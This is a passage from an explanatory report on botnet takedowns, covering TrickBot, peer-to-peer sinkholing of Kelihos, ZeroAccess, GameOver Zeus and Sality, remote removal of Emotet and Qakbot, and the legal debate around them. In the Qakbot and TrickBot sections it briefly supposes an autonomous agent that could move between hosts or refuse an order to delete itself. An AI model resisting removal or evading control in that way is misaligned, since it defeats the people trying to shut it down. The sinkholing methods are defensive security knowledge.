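TrickBot differed because its operators were active and fought back. The malware had infected more than a million devices since 2016, and its customers used it to install ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. Microsoft wanted to disable TrickBot before the American election on 3 November 2020. MSSP Alert reported that the company began planning in April and settled the plan in October.

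Microsoft announced the operation on 12 October, and at first it appeared to have failed. Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal malware by imitating infected machines, listed 18 addresses from the court order. The order was largely out of date, as only four of the 18 were still among the 50 addresses that TrickBot's operators were giving to their bots that day. Of those 50, 19 were working.

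Microsoft then went back to court for further orders as the operators set up new servers. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) gives its count up to 18 October:

| | Identified | Disabled | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original servers | 69 | 62 | 7 |
| Replacements | 59 | 58 | 1 |
| Total | 128 | 120 | 8 |

The seven original servers still running were infected routers and similar devices. Internet providers had to clean them without disconnecting their owners.

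The speed of removal mattered more than Microsoft's headline figure of 94 per cent removed. The operators had added 59 servers in about a week, or roughly eight a day. The average number working at any moment is the number added per day multiplied by how many days each one lasts. If Microsoft disabled each server three hours after it appeared, about one replacement would be working at a time. If it took three days, there would be about 24. Microsoft said that it had found and disabled some servers in less than three hours, and that one host had acted within six minutes of notification, but it did not give an average.

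Intel 471's *That was quick* (2020) reported that another criminal service, Emotet, was spreading TrickBot again on 14 October. But the pressure eventually had an effect, and by 6 November Intel 471 could find no working control server, according to its *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020). Three days later, a new version of TrickBot appeared in a spam campaign. TrickBot's operators had meanwhile continued their ransomware attacks using another program, BazarLoader.

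Microsoft was not solely responsible for this outcome. Intel 471 attributes two earlier attacks on TrickBot, on 22 September and 1 October, to the US military's Cyber Command, which apparently gained access to the control servers and set the bots to contact themselves instead. The operators restored service within 24 hours of the first attack and took longer after the second. The attacks needed no cooperation from hosts, but on this evidence they did less lasting damage than weeks of repeated removals.

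### Should a private company do this?

Brian Foster, chief technology officer of the network-security firm Damballa, was one of the best-known critics of how companies ran takedowns. In 2013 he argued that they acted haphazardly, overlooked backup channels and failed to get operators arrested. "Sometime I wonder if these takedowns are done by the marketing team", he told Lemos (2013), in *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says*. He wanted companies to form broader coalitions and analyze the malware more fully before acting, but did not object to takedowns as such.

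Boscovich acknowledged that "the jury is still out" on whether the number of botnets had fallen. In Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013), he pointed instead to cleaned computers, public awareness and better relations between companies and police. These benefits are real but hard to measure, and a company could claim them after almost any operation.

Nadji and colleagues, one of whom worked at Damballa, tried to measure how many malicious domains Microsoft had missed. They looked for names that shared servers with the seized ones and were also used by known malware, then compared how often computers looked up each group. In a 2012 operation against names under 3322.org, a Chinese dynamic DNS service, the wider group drew about 14 times as many lookups as the names Microsoft had redirected. In the ZeuS operation, the malware-linked names drew slightly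 fewer lookups than those in the court order, which suggests that Microsoft had found most of them. Foster's criticism therefore fits some operations much better than others.

The same study found signs that Microsoft had redirected ZeuS domains that the court order did not list. If so, the judge's approval was a weaker check than it appeared, since the botnet operators were unlikely to object in court.

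The Dutch firm Fox-IT said that the ZeuS case had compromised large police investigations in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that Microsoft had published information researchers had shared in confidence. Boscovich told Krebs on Security that Microsoft had believed the information was free to use and had no way of knowing about secret investigations. He compared his unit to emergency doctors, who stop the bleeding before the surgeon arrives. Evidence from a civil case could help prosecutors later.

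His reply explains why Microsoft did not wait for arrests, but it does not solve the coordination problem. If police cannot tell a company what they are investigating, the company cannot avoid interfering with the investigation. David Dittrich of the University of Washington, who was more cautious than either side, advised those planning takedowns to seek cooperation first and escalate step by step, because their actions might be illegal in the country where the affected computer was.

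### What the procedure needs

A court order is only useful if the plaintiff can say exactly what it wants seized. Microsoft could do this for Rustock's servers and even for domain names that the Necurs botnet had not yet registered. It is much harder when criminals and innocent customers share a domain, as they did at No-IP.

A court order also works only if someone within the court's reach controls each domain or address it lists. VeriSign, the US company that runs the .com registry, had to obey an order about .com domains. But TrickBot kept a fallback name in EmerDNS, a decentralised naming system that no company runs, so there was nobody to serve with an order. Foreign hosts and registries could refuse, though many helped.

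Finally, the target has to stay on the same servers until the order arrives. Most of the TrickBot addresses that Intel 471 listed had gone out of use before Microsoft announced the operation. Follow-up orders shortened the delay to hours, but they depended on about six months of preparation and on Microsoft continuing to watch for new servers. If an autonomous agent ran on rented servers, a plaintiff could name the host in an order. But if the agent could change hosts by itself, the plaintiff would need orders within hours from the first day.

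Microsoft now expects to repeat its takedowns. After pursuing Storm-1152, a group linked to fraudulent Outlook accounts, it wrote that "no operation is a one-and-done". In May 2025 it used a civil order against Lumma, a password stealer that criminals rent. In 2026, responding to a dispute over a researcher who had published unpatched flaws, it said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Other researchers took the statement as a threat, according to Windows Central's *They will ruin my life*.

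## Peer-to-peer botnets: taking down a network with no central server

A court order is useful against a botnet only if there is a server or domain name to seize, and a peer-to-peer botnet may have no server worth seizing. Defenders have still taken over several of these networks, mainly by corrupting the lists that bots use to find each other.

### Peer lists and signed commands

Each bot stores a peer list of other bots' addresses. It regularly contacts some of them to check that they still answer and to ask for new commands and more addresses. It drops peers that have gone silent and adds new ones, so the network keeps working as owners switch off or clean their computers. *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies* (Yen and Reiter, 2012) reports that a new Waledac bot came with 200 addresses built in and that its list could grow to 500.

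Most bots cannot receive these contacts because a home router or company firewall blocks incoming connections. They can only make outgoing ones, so the network relies on the reachable minority to stay connected. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) studied the peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012 and found that 60 to 87 per cent of the machines they could list were unreachable from outside.

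Operators usually sign the commands that bots pass on, as Conficker's author did with updates. Police who seize an infected machine therefore can't use it to command the others, because it doesn't contain the private key. Some peer-to-peer botnets also use central servers, for example to collect stolen passwords. Rossow and colleagues found that shutting down these servers usually has little effect, because the operator can use the peer-to-peer network to direct the bots to new ones.

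### Removing the best-connected bots

One plan is to disconnect the bots that most others depend on. Yen and Reiter tested this on simulated botnets of 5,000 machines, in which a few machines had many connections and most had few. They measured the share of machines left in the largest connected piece, which is roughly the share the operator can still command. They also measured how efficiently the machines could communicate. They averaged 1 divided by the number of steps between two machines over all pairs, counting pairs with no route as zero, and compared the result with its value before the takedown.

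The effect of removing a bot depends on its position. In a line of three bots, the two neighbouring pairs are one step apart and the two ends are two steps apart, so the inverse distances add up to 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. Removing an end bot reduces the sum to 1, or 40 per cent of the original efficiency, while removing the middle bot disconnects the other two and reduces it to zero.

In the simulations, removing the best-connected machines did much more damage than removing the same number at random. Earlier studies had found the same but had ignored assortativity, the tendency of machines to link to others with a similar number of connections. Assortativity is measured as the correlation, across all links, between how many other links the two connected machines have. It is zero in a random network. Yen and Reiter simulated Waledac's rules for exchanging peers and got an average of 0.39, higher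 than in social networks. Among 13 real Storm bots it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, although those machines were on one research network and may have contacted each other unusually often.

A botnet is harder to break up when its machines link mostly to others with a similar number of connections, a property called assortativity. Removing the best-connected machines then takes out one cluster, and the poorly connected machines keep most of their neighbours. This protection weakened when assortativity rose above about 0.6, because too few machines joined the clusters together. When bots that had lost a neighbour could link to another machine a few steps away, the network's efficiency recovered considerably. After 2 per cent of machines were removed at random, some networks ended up with shorter routes than before.

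Removing fairly well-connected machines whose neighbours had few links to one another did the most damage to communication and was the hardest to recover from, because these machines were often the only bridges between clusters. Yet even after 10 per cent of machines were removed, the largest connected piece held more than four-fifths of the original network.

Defenders also have to find the machines before they can remove them. A crawler is a program that asks each bot it can reach for its peer list, then repeats this with the bots on that list. In one day, the crawler that Rossow and colleagues ran on the larger of two Sality networks found 22,351 addresses. Their sensor, a fake bot that waited for others to contact it, recorded 912,090. Disconnecting even the few per cent of machines in Yen and Reiter's tests would have required persuading a great many internet providers or owners to act.

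### Replacing the peer lists

Peer-list replacement leaves the infected machines running and changes the addresses they contact. It depends on two weaknesses that Rossow and colleagues consider inherent in these networks: bots have to cooperate with other bots, and they can't securely verify each other's identities, because that would require a central authority. A signature protects the operator's commands but doesn't show whether a peer is genuine.

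Defenders first reverse-engineer the malware to learn how bots exchange and rank addresses. They map the network with crawlers and sensors, then run their own peers, called sinkholes, and get bots to add them to their peer lists. Next they have to remove the genuine entries by overwriting them or making bots discard them. After that, a bot that requests replacement peers receives the addresses of more sinkholes, so the network's repair mechanism helps the defenders.

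Defenders have to replace almost every entry in the bots' peer lists. Rossow and colleagues define success as every live bot having the address of at least one sinkhole and of no other reachable peer. Suppose each bot lists 500 peers and defenders have replaced 99 per cent of all entries, spread at random. Bots still have five genuine addresses on average, and the chance that a given bot has none is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. If defenders replace 99.9 per cent, about 39 per cent of bots still have a genuine address. Some of those peers will be offline, but a few working links may be enough for an operator to send out a repair.

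Several design choices make this harder:

- Signed commands rule out a remote clean-up, as they did with Conficker, so a successful takeover still leaves every machine infected.
- Reputation checks favour peers with a record of answering. Sality used them, and Rossow and colleagues judged that they complicated attacks considerably. GameOver Zeus automatically blocked sinkholes that contacted its bots too often.
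- Backup channels let bots find the operator again after they lose their peers. Several botnets recovered in this way from attacks that had at first succeeded.

Defenders therefore have to block the backup channels at the same time, which has become more difficult. Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, had four control channels, and CrowdStrike and its partners struck all of them at once in May 2026. One channel stored control server addresses in transactions on the Solana blockchain, which nobody can take offline by ordinary means, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*. Defenders can still disconnect the servers at those addresses, but the operator can publish new addresses.

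The botnets also differed in how many addresses they exchanged and how often. These are the figures that Rossow and colleagues published:

| Botnet | Most peers sent in one exchange | Time between rounds of contact | Addresses seen in one day, November 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, third version | 250 | 10 minutes | 15,017 (crawler only) |
| ZeroAccess, second version | 16 | about 4 minutes | 1,403,749 (four networks added together) |
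| GameOver Zeus | 10 | 30 minutes | 193,495 |
| Sality, both networks | 1 | 40 minutes | 1,007,899 (two networks added together) |

The counts are of internet addresses, not machines. All else being equal, false entries should spread fastest in a botnet like Kelihos, where one message could carry 250 of them.

### Kelihos

Kelihos sent spam and stole personal data. It emerged in late 2010 as the apparent successor to Waledac, which Microsoft had attacked that February. Kaspersky and Microsoft took over the first version in September 2011, when it had an estimated 40,000 machines.

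A group of security companies and researchers took over the second version in March 2012. According to an account published by Sophos, they added fake entries to the bots' peer lists, and these spread through the network until they had replaced all the real ones. *Down the sinkhole*, a magazine feature on the operation, puts the number of machines at more than 100,000. The sinkhole kept the machines under the group's control but did not remove the malware from them. A third version replaced the second within about a day.

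Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike targeted the third version in 2013. He found that its bots preferred peers that had been active recently and blacklisted inactive ones. He wrote a program that behaved like a bot and sent poisoned peer lists, according to a Threatpost report republished by Vulners.

Kelihos came back again and ran until April 2017, when another takedown coincided with its operator's arrest. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* also identifies him as the main figure behind Storm and Waledac. The earlier takeovers had worked technically, but each took only the computers infected at the time, leaving him with his code, his customers and the means to infect more.

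### ZeroAccess

ZeroAccess installed other malware for payment and was best known for click fraud. Its first version appeared in mid-2009 and its second in early 2012. Rossow and colleagues considered it relatively easy to sinkhole, although it was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets they studied.

Symantec was preparing to do this when it noticed, in June 2013, that the operators were distributing an update that fixed the weakness it planned to exploit. It went ahead in July and cut off more than half a million of the roughly 1.9 million bots. The operators kept control of the rest, presumably because many of those bots already had the update.

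In December 2013 Microsoft and Europol instead targeted the servers that told the bots which advertisements to click, and left the peer-to-peer network alone. Within a day the operators used that network to send new instructions, much as Rossow's group had predicted for botnets of this kind. The operators then unexpectedly sent an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG" and stopped the fraud. The network survived, and a remnant of the botnet was clicking on advertisements again by January 2015.

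### GameOver Zeus

The peer-to-peer version of the ZeuS banking malware, usually called GameOver Zeus, appeared in September 2011. Its author seems to have designed it to withstand the attacks that researchers routinely made on older versions. It also distributed CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program. The FBI estimated that GameOver Zeus had infected between 500,000 and a million computers.

Police from more than ten countries and a large group of companies moved against the GameOver Zeus botnet at the start of June 2014. Bots that lost their peers fell back on domain names generated by an algorithm, so researchers reconstructed the algorithm and sinkholed the names from two lists, one for Russia's .ru and one for all other endings. At the same time, they spread a peer list that stopped the operator from introducing new peers. According to CrowdStrike, police and their partners also disrupted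 his back-end servers so that he could not regain control in the first few hours.

The original network did not recover, although the alleged operator escaped arrest. About five weeks later, criminals began to distribute a variant that had no peer-to-peer channel and relied on generated domain names, a weakness that defenders had exploited against Srizbi and Conficker. The developers may have dropped the peer-to-peer protocol because defenders understood it so well. They also had to rebuild the botnet through new infections, because the sinkhole had captured the old bots.

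### Sality

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files. Its peer-to-peer version appeared in early 2008, and the operator eventually ran two separate networks with different encryption keys. According to CrowdStrike, Sality grew considerably from the summer of 2017, when it began to exploit a Windows flaw known as EternalBlue. Over its last eight years, it mainly installed a program that replaced cryptocurrency addresses copied to the clipboard with the operator's own. CrowdStrike estimates that this earned him at least $150,000 (Help Net Security, *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run*, 2026).

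Every 40 minutes, each Sality bot checked whether its super peers, the reachable machines on its list, were still online. Super peers that answered gained reputation, and the bot eventually deleted those that repeatedly failed to answer. This reputation system had protected Sality from fake peers. *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike manipulated the check so that bots deleted their genuine super peers, then put sinkholes in the emptied lists. CrowdStrike could not contact the bots behind firewalls, so it had to wait for them to call a sinkhole.

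Sality's commands were web addresses from which bots downloaded malware. A bot might still have used an old command during the changeover. American authorities therefore seized Sality's domains in the United States, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others hosted in Europe, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (2026).

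Europol says it began supporting work against Sality in 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the final weeks. Werner, who had also worked on the 2013 resilience study, told Reuters that the Sality takeover was the most complex botnet takeover CrowdStrike had ever done. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (2026) repeats the remark.

Published figures for Sality's size measure different things and are easy to confuse. Europol reported a peak of one million machines and a total of 11 million internet addresses over two decades. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) presented the second figure as 11 million infected devices, but one device can use many addresses over the years. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) originally put the number of machines cut off at more than 15,000. *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but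 Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* (Smith, 2026), published by a company that sells anti-malware software, reported that CrowdStrike's count had risen to more than 33,000 by 4 September. Bots behind firewalls could explain the rise if they were still connecting.

CrowdStrike called the damage to the botnet irrecoverable. That may be true of the isolated bots, but they are still infected, and the clipboard program can keep redirecting payments. Shadowserver is working with internet providers to notify their owners. The police announced no arrests and did not identify the operator, and The Record said it was unclear whether he would try to rebuild.

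### What decentralisation cost in time

| Botnet | Peer-to-peer version appeared | Peer lists replaced | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, first version | Late 2010 | September 2011 | Less than a year |
| GameOver Zeus | September 2011 | June 2014 | 2 years 9 months |
| ZeroAccess | Mid-2009 | July 2013, in part | About 4 years |
| Sality | Early 2008 | August 2026 | About 18 years 6 months |

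The decentralised design accounts for only part of these delays. ZeroAccess lasted about four years although it was fairly easy to attack, and Rossow and colleagues concluded that resilience alone could not explain how long such botnets survived. Microsoft needed eight years of tracking and planning to disrupt Necurs, even though defenders could do so through its domain names. Sality probably also lasted partly because it made only modest money, which made it a less urgent target than a botnet that emptied bank accounts.

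Decentralisation most clearly made takedowns harder to prepare. Defenders had to understand each botnet's protocol in detail before they could act, and one update could make that work useless, as nearly happened to Symantec. They also had to complete almost all of the takedown at once, whereas Microsoft could go back to court for the TrickBot servers it had missed. But once defenders had a working method, they needed less outside help. The bots spread the false addresses across borders without any registry's consent, and coalitions needed domain seizures mainly to close the remaining routes.

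Defenders were able to isolate nearly all the bots in a decentralised network, even one with reputation checks. The long delay still mattered because the operators could use their botnets in the meantime. In November 2012, about a million addresses a day appeared across the two Sality networks. By the takedown, the botnet had shrunk by more than nine-tenths, so its operator had lost control of most of the machines Sality had infected before the sinkholes reached them.

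## Seizing servers and cleaning infected machines: Emotet and Qakbot

Police who hold a botnet's control servers can sometimes order the bots to delete their malware, which defenders could not do with Conficker or Sality. When the bots check for commands or updates, police can reply with an order to stop or an update that uninstalls the malware. The machine's owner doesn't have to do anything and usually doesn't notice.

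### Coreflood

US authorities first got a court's permission to do this in 2011, against a botnet called Coreflood that stole banking passwords. By 2008 it had infected about 378,000 PCs, including some at hospitals and government agencies, according to Krebs on Security (2011). On 12 April 2011 the government seized five control servers and took over the botnet's domain names. A federal court in Connecticut also allowed it to run a substitute server that sent infected machines a command to stop running Coreflood. The Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit that maintains basic internet software, wrote control software that could send only that command, according to Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons*.

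The command worked because Coreflood was old. Its bots did not check who was sending them commands, while many newer botnets do, as Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out.

Coreflood tried to start again whenever its host computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command. The server replied only to computers in the United States, because the court's order applied only there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that between 13 and 22 April, daily contacts from bots to the server fell by nearly 90 per cent in the United States and by more than 75 per cent abroad.

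The foreign machines never received the stop command, so most of the decline probably had another cause. The government's explanation was that Coreflood could no longer update itself, which gave antivirus companies time to release signatures that recognised its latest versions. The FBI had also notified more owners in the United States than abroad, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The stop command still helped owners deal with infections. A hospital network that found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers could repair them without rushing to stop the loss of data.

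Krebs on Security reported in June that the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims who had agreed in writing to have Coreflood removed, and that none of them had reported any harm. By then the FBI wanted to switch off the substitute server, because monitoring it took a lot of staff time and the botnet had stopped shrinking. An FBI agent told the court that Coreflood would start running again on the machines that still had it. The seized domain names would keep its operators from reaching those machines.

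Asking each owner for consent was slow. In two months the FBI got consent from 24 victims of a botnet with hundreds of thousands of machines. Later operations did not ask each owner first.

### One warrant for the whole country

The Coreflood case relied on a civil injunction, but US prosecutors now usually ask for a search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Until 2016, the rule generally required a warrant from a judge in the district where the property was. There are 94 federal districts, and a large botnet is likely to have machines in all of them. The Justice Department argued in 2013 that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants "would be impossible as a practical matter", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024).

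Rule 41(b)(6)(B), an amendment that took effect in 2016, lets a single magistrate judge authorise remote searches in every district. The investigation must concern damage to computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts. Most large botnets easily qualify. Prosecutors used the rule in the final operation against Kelihos.

Officers normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They must make reasonable efforts to tell the owners of the infected machines, which in practice has meant posting a notice on the FBI's website and asking internet providers to contact their customers. A judge can delay the notice, generally for up to 30 days, if it might alert the botnet's operators.

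The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying information, but it does not mention deleting anything. Prosecutors argue that the malware is evidence and an instrument of the crime, and that a warrant can therefore cover it. They made this argument about Cyclops Blink, a botnet of network devices that the United States attributed to Russian military intelligence. In that case, the FBI removed malware only from the devices that relayed commands, not from the ordinary bots.

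The amendment let one warrant cover computers in many American districts, but the FBI's botnet warrants still cover only computers in the United States. For machines elsewhere, the FBI needs foreign police, who act under their own laws. Yet a file placed on one server in a botnet's update channel can reach bots in every country, including countries whose authorities have not agreed to it.

### Emotet

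Emotet appeared in 2014 as a Trojan that stole banking passwords. Its operators later turned it into a loader and sold access to infected computers to other criminals. The groups behind TrickBot and the Ryuk ransomware benefited, according to Eurojust and Europol's joint statement, *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

The malware spread by email, mostly in Word documents that asked the reader to enable macros (small programs inside the document). It copied the victim's inbox, contacts and mail password, then sent infected messages to people the victim knew. Later versions replied to emails the victim had not answered, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, by a researcher who has worked on several botnet takedowns.

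In 2017 Emotet infected a school district in North Carolina. Its network was down for about two weeks, and the infection cost more than $1.4 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* put Emotet's total damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Ukrainian police estimated $2.5 billion, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

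Emotet's bots communicated with their operators through three layers of servers. Each bot had a list of several dozen addresses, typically of web servers that had been hacked without their owners' knowledge, and tried them about every 15 minutes. Those servers forwarded the traffic to a second layer, which the operators rented, and the second layer forwarded it to a third, where the operators had their control panels. Disconnecting the hacked web servers would have done little, because the operators could replace them.

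Police therefore targeted the rented servers. The operation involved the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, with help from Sweden. Police in several of these countries gained access to servers on their own territory. Around 26 January 2021, a foreign police force working with the FBI replaced the Emotet file on one of these servers with a file of its own. Press reports identified the force as Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA.

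When a bot next fetched its scheduled update, it installed the police file. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced the operators' list of servers with a list of police servers. After that, the operators could not reach the bot even if they still had working servers elsewhere. The police servers did not pass the traffic on, but they recorded the bots' addresses so that someone could notify the owners of the infected machines.

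The FBI obtained American warrants although it had not placed the file itself. Its affidavit, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), explains that a court might decide that the American and foreign police were acting as a joint venture. The FBI had to renew the warrants every two weeks because a computer that was switched off could not collect the file. By 19 February about 2,000 computers in the United States had received it, but thousands of others infected at some point since April 2020 had not.

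### How many machines the police reached

Police had identified the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected with Emotet between April 2020 and January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. In April 2021 the BKA said it had redirected the malware on "more than 50,000 IT systems" to its own servers, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. That is about 3 per cent of 1.6 million. But WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a bulletin for American water utilities, said roughly one million systems were still infected that month.

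The BKA's figure is the more reliable count of machines under police control, because its servers were receiving the connections. The 1.6 million is a total for nearly ten months. Owners would have cleaned many of those machines before the takedown, and others may be counted more than once. The operation therefore probably reached more than 3 per cent of the active botnet, but these figures do not show how much more.

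The police file also contained a removal routine, set for 25 April 2021. Researchers who first examined it misread the date as 25 March because the code numbers months from zero. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), analysts at the security company Malwarebytes, describe how the routine worked. Before the deadline, the file behaved much like ordinary Emotet but contacted police servers. Afterwards, it deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that started the malware, tried to move the program file to a temporary folder, and stopped. The move failed because of a bug, but the remaining file was harmless because nothing would start it.

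The BKA said it waited almost three months so that it could identify infected systems and collect evidence, and so that owners could do a full clean-up. The clean-up mattered because the file removed only Emotet, not any ransomware or password stealer that Emotet had already installed. An owner who learned of the infection in February could look for these programs, but deleting Emotet at once would have removed the clearest sign of a break-in.

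It is unclear whether the removal also covered American computers. The FBI's affidavit describes the new keys and server list but does not mention an uninstall date, and WaterISAC reported doubts about this at the time.

### Emotet's return

On the evening of Sunday 14 November 2021, researchers monitoring TrickBot saw its bots download a new file that had been compiled about half an hour earlier. cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021), the first public report, identified the file as Emotet because its network traffic and the way its code was disguised closely matched the old version's. The new version used different encryption and now communicated over ordinary secure web connections.

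This was 291 days after the police announced the takedown. Emotet had helped spread TrickBot in 2020, and TrickBot's surviving bots now supplied Emotet with new machines. Emotet's operators did not need the computers that the police had redirected or cleaned, because a partner could install their malware on others.

Dark Reading reported that the new Emotet soon consisted of two botnets and had commands the old version lacked. Scott Scheferman of the security firm Eclypsium thought the operators had used the break to reorganise and now relied less on services bought from other criminals. The takedown had not removed the source code or the people who could work on it.

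### Qakbot

Qakbot, also known as Qbot, was another loader that spread through email. Its operators sold access to ransomware groups, including Conti, REvil and Black Basta. In an affidavit that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) filed on 21 August 2023, the FBI described records it had found on computers used by the botnet's administrators. The records showed fees between October 2021 and April 2023 connected with about $58 million in ransoms. In one case, a company paid roughly $100,000, of which about $48,000 went to an address supplied by a Qakbot administrator.

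The FBI had identified about 700,000 computers with an active infection between September 2022 and June 2023, around 200,000 of them in the United States. Each had a list of 10 to 20 other infected computers that the operators had turned into relays by installing an extra module. The infected computers tried to contact these relays every one to four minutes. The relays forwarded the traffic through a rented server to the main control server, which was also rented and outside the United States.

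The FBI knew the encryption keys and the commands built into the malware. Its plan had four steps:

1. Identify the computers currently acting as relays.
2. Tell each relay to install an FBI module with a new encryption key, which locked out the operators.
3. Tell the relays to forward traffic to an FBI server in place of the operators' servers.
4. Wait for the ordinary bots to make contact, then tell them to download a file that uninstalled Qakbot.

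Police in France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia took part in the Qakbot takedown. The authorities seized servers in the United States and Europe on 26 August, according to Silicon UK's *FBI Leads Takedown Of Qakbot Malware Infecting 700,000 Computers*. The American government announced the operation three days later, along with the seizure of $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

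The $8.6 million was probably a modest part of what Qakbot had earned. If its administrators usually took the same share as in the $100,000 case, they would have received about $28 million from the ransoms in those records alone. But one case is weak evidence of their usual share, and they may have spent much of the money or shared it with others.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* gives 700,000 as the number of computers identified, not the number cleaned. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the operation removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of Windows machines. Computers infected the previous autumn may no longer have had the malware by August, and others may not have connected during the two weeks the warrant allowed.

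The Qakbot plan was much quicker than the one for Emotet. A bot that contacted a relay every few minutes could lose the malware on the first day. The plan worked only because Qakbot accepted commands from anyone who had the right keys. An autonomous agent that could judge its instructions might refuse an order to delete itself, and it might not have an update channel.

In December 2023 Microsoft reported a new Qakbot campaign that had begun on 11 December, 104 days after the American announcement. It started with a small number of emails to hotels and similar businesses. The emails claimed to be from an employee of the US tax authority and delivered a version of Qakbot that Microsoft had not seen before. According to an indictment of Qakbot's alleged leader that the Justice Department unsealed in May 2025, the operators also turned to flooding a company's employees with unwanted email and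 then posing as technical support to get into its network, a method that required no botnet.

### What the two operations left behind

| | Emotet | Qakbot |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown announced | 27 January 2021 | 29 August 2023 |
| Infected computers identified | About 1.6 million | About 700,000 |
| Reported reach of the police file | More than 50,000 systems | Tens of thousands of machines |
| Removal of the malware | 25 April 2021 | From the start of the operation |
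| First reported return | 14 November 2021 | 11 December 2023 |
| Days from announcement to return | 291 | 104 |

Both operations seized the control servers and cut off the existing bots, but neither made the botnet's business impossible. Both groups of operators could still produce new versions of their malware, which suggests they had kept the source code and at least some of their programmers. Ransomware groups still wanted access to company networks. Emotet also had a partner botnet that could replace its lost machines, while Qakbot's operators started again with small email campaigns.

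Qakbot came back in about a third of the time Emotet took, although the police had removed it sooner and had also seized money. This comparison makes Qakbot look more resilient than it was, because it returned with only a few emails to hotels, while Emotet returned with two working botnets. Researchers watching for a well-known name may also notice even a minor campaign. Two cases are too few to show whether removing the malware delayed either group.

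The clean-up had more certain benefits for the owners of the machines, because these did not depend on whether the operators stayed away. A ransomware group that had bought access to a computer through Qakbot could not use that access once the malware was gone. To regain a machine, the operators had to infect it again, whereas they could have recovered a sinkholed botnet intact if a domain name had lapsed.

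### Web shells, routers and PlugX

American courts have since approved similar operations against malware used for espionage. In April 2021 the FBI asked a court for permission to remove web shells from privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder control a server through a web page. The FBI deleted hundreds of them but did not patch the flaws the intruders had used to get in, so servers whose owners did nothing were still vulnerable to a new attack.

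In another case, the FBI studied computers infected with Snake, malware used by a hacking group called Turla, with the owners' consent. It worked out how to control the malware remotely, then sought a warrant to send commands that would permanently disable it on other machines. This shows that police do not always need to seize a control server, but they do need a way to send commands that the malware will execute. In this case, finding one required physical access to some of the infected computers.

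Home and small-office routers are harder to protect. The KV botnet consisted mainly of old Cisco and Netgear routers that Chinese state hackers used to hide their attacks on American infrastructure. In December 2023 the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and blocked their connections to the botnet. The Justice Department warned that the block would last only until the owner restarted the router, which could then be infected again. The manufacturers had stopped issuing security updates for most of these models, so their owners could not patch them and would have had to replace them. The Congressional Research Service lists minimum security standards for such devices among the measures Congress could consider.

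One version of PlugX, a spying program also linked to Chinese state hackers, copied itself to USB drives and kept spreading after its operators had apparently abandoned it. Sekoia, a French security company, took over the address that this version contacted and found that the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. French police organised the command's use abroad. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States, under nine warrants obtained since the previous August. A cleaned computer could still be reinfected from a USB drive, because no command sent over the internet could reach a drive that was unplugged.

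### Changing private computers without asking

In these later operations, the police changed thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Some people had already objected to the Coreflood uninstall command in 2011, when the FBI still asked owners for consent first. The security researcher Gunter Ollmann expected the argument to "rage on" but thought forcing the removal would do more good than harm, according to Dark Reading's *Feds Ready To Take Next Step Of Uninstalling Coreflood Malware*.

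Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) criticised the Qakbot warrant as too broad. The warrant was five pages long and contained little about probable cause. Techdirt also thought the warrant seemed to let the FBI enter every computer it could reach and find out afterwards which were infected.

The longer affidavit behind the warrant largely addresses that last concern. Only a computer with Qakbot had the server list and keys needed to communicate with the botnet, so an uninfected machine would never have contacted the FBI's server. The affidavit also ruled out collecting the content of owners' files and communications. It is less reassuring about the computers used as relays. The FBI installed its own module on them, routed other victims' traffic through them, and asked to delay telling their owners for up to 30 days after it had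 finished.

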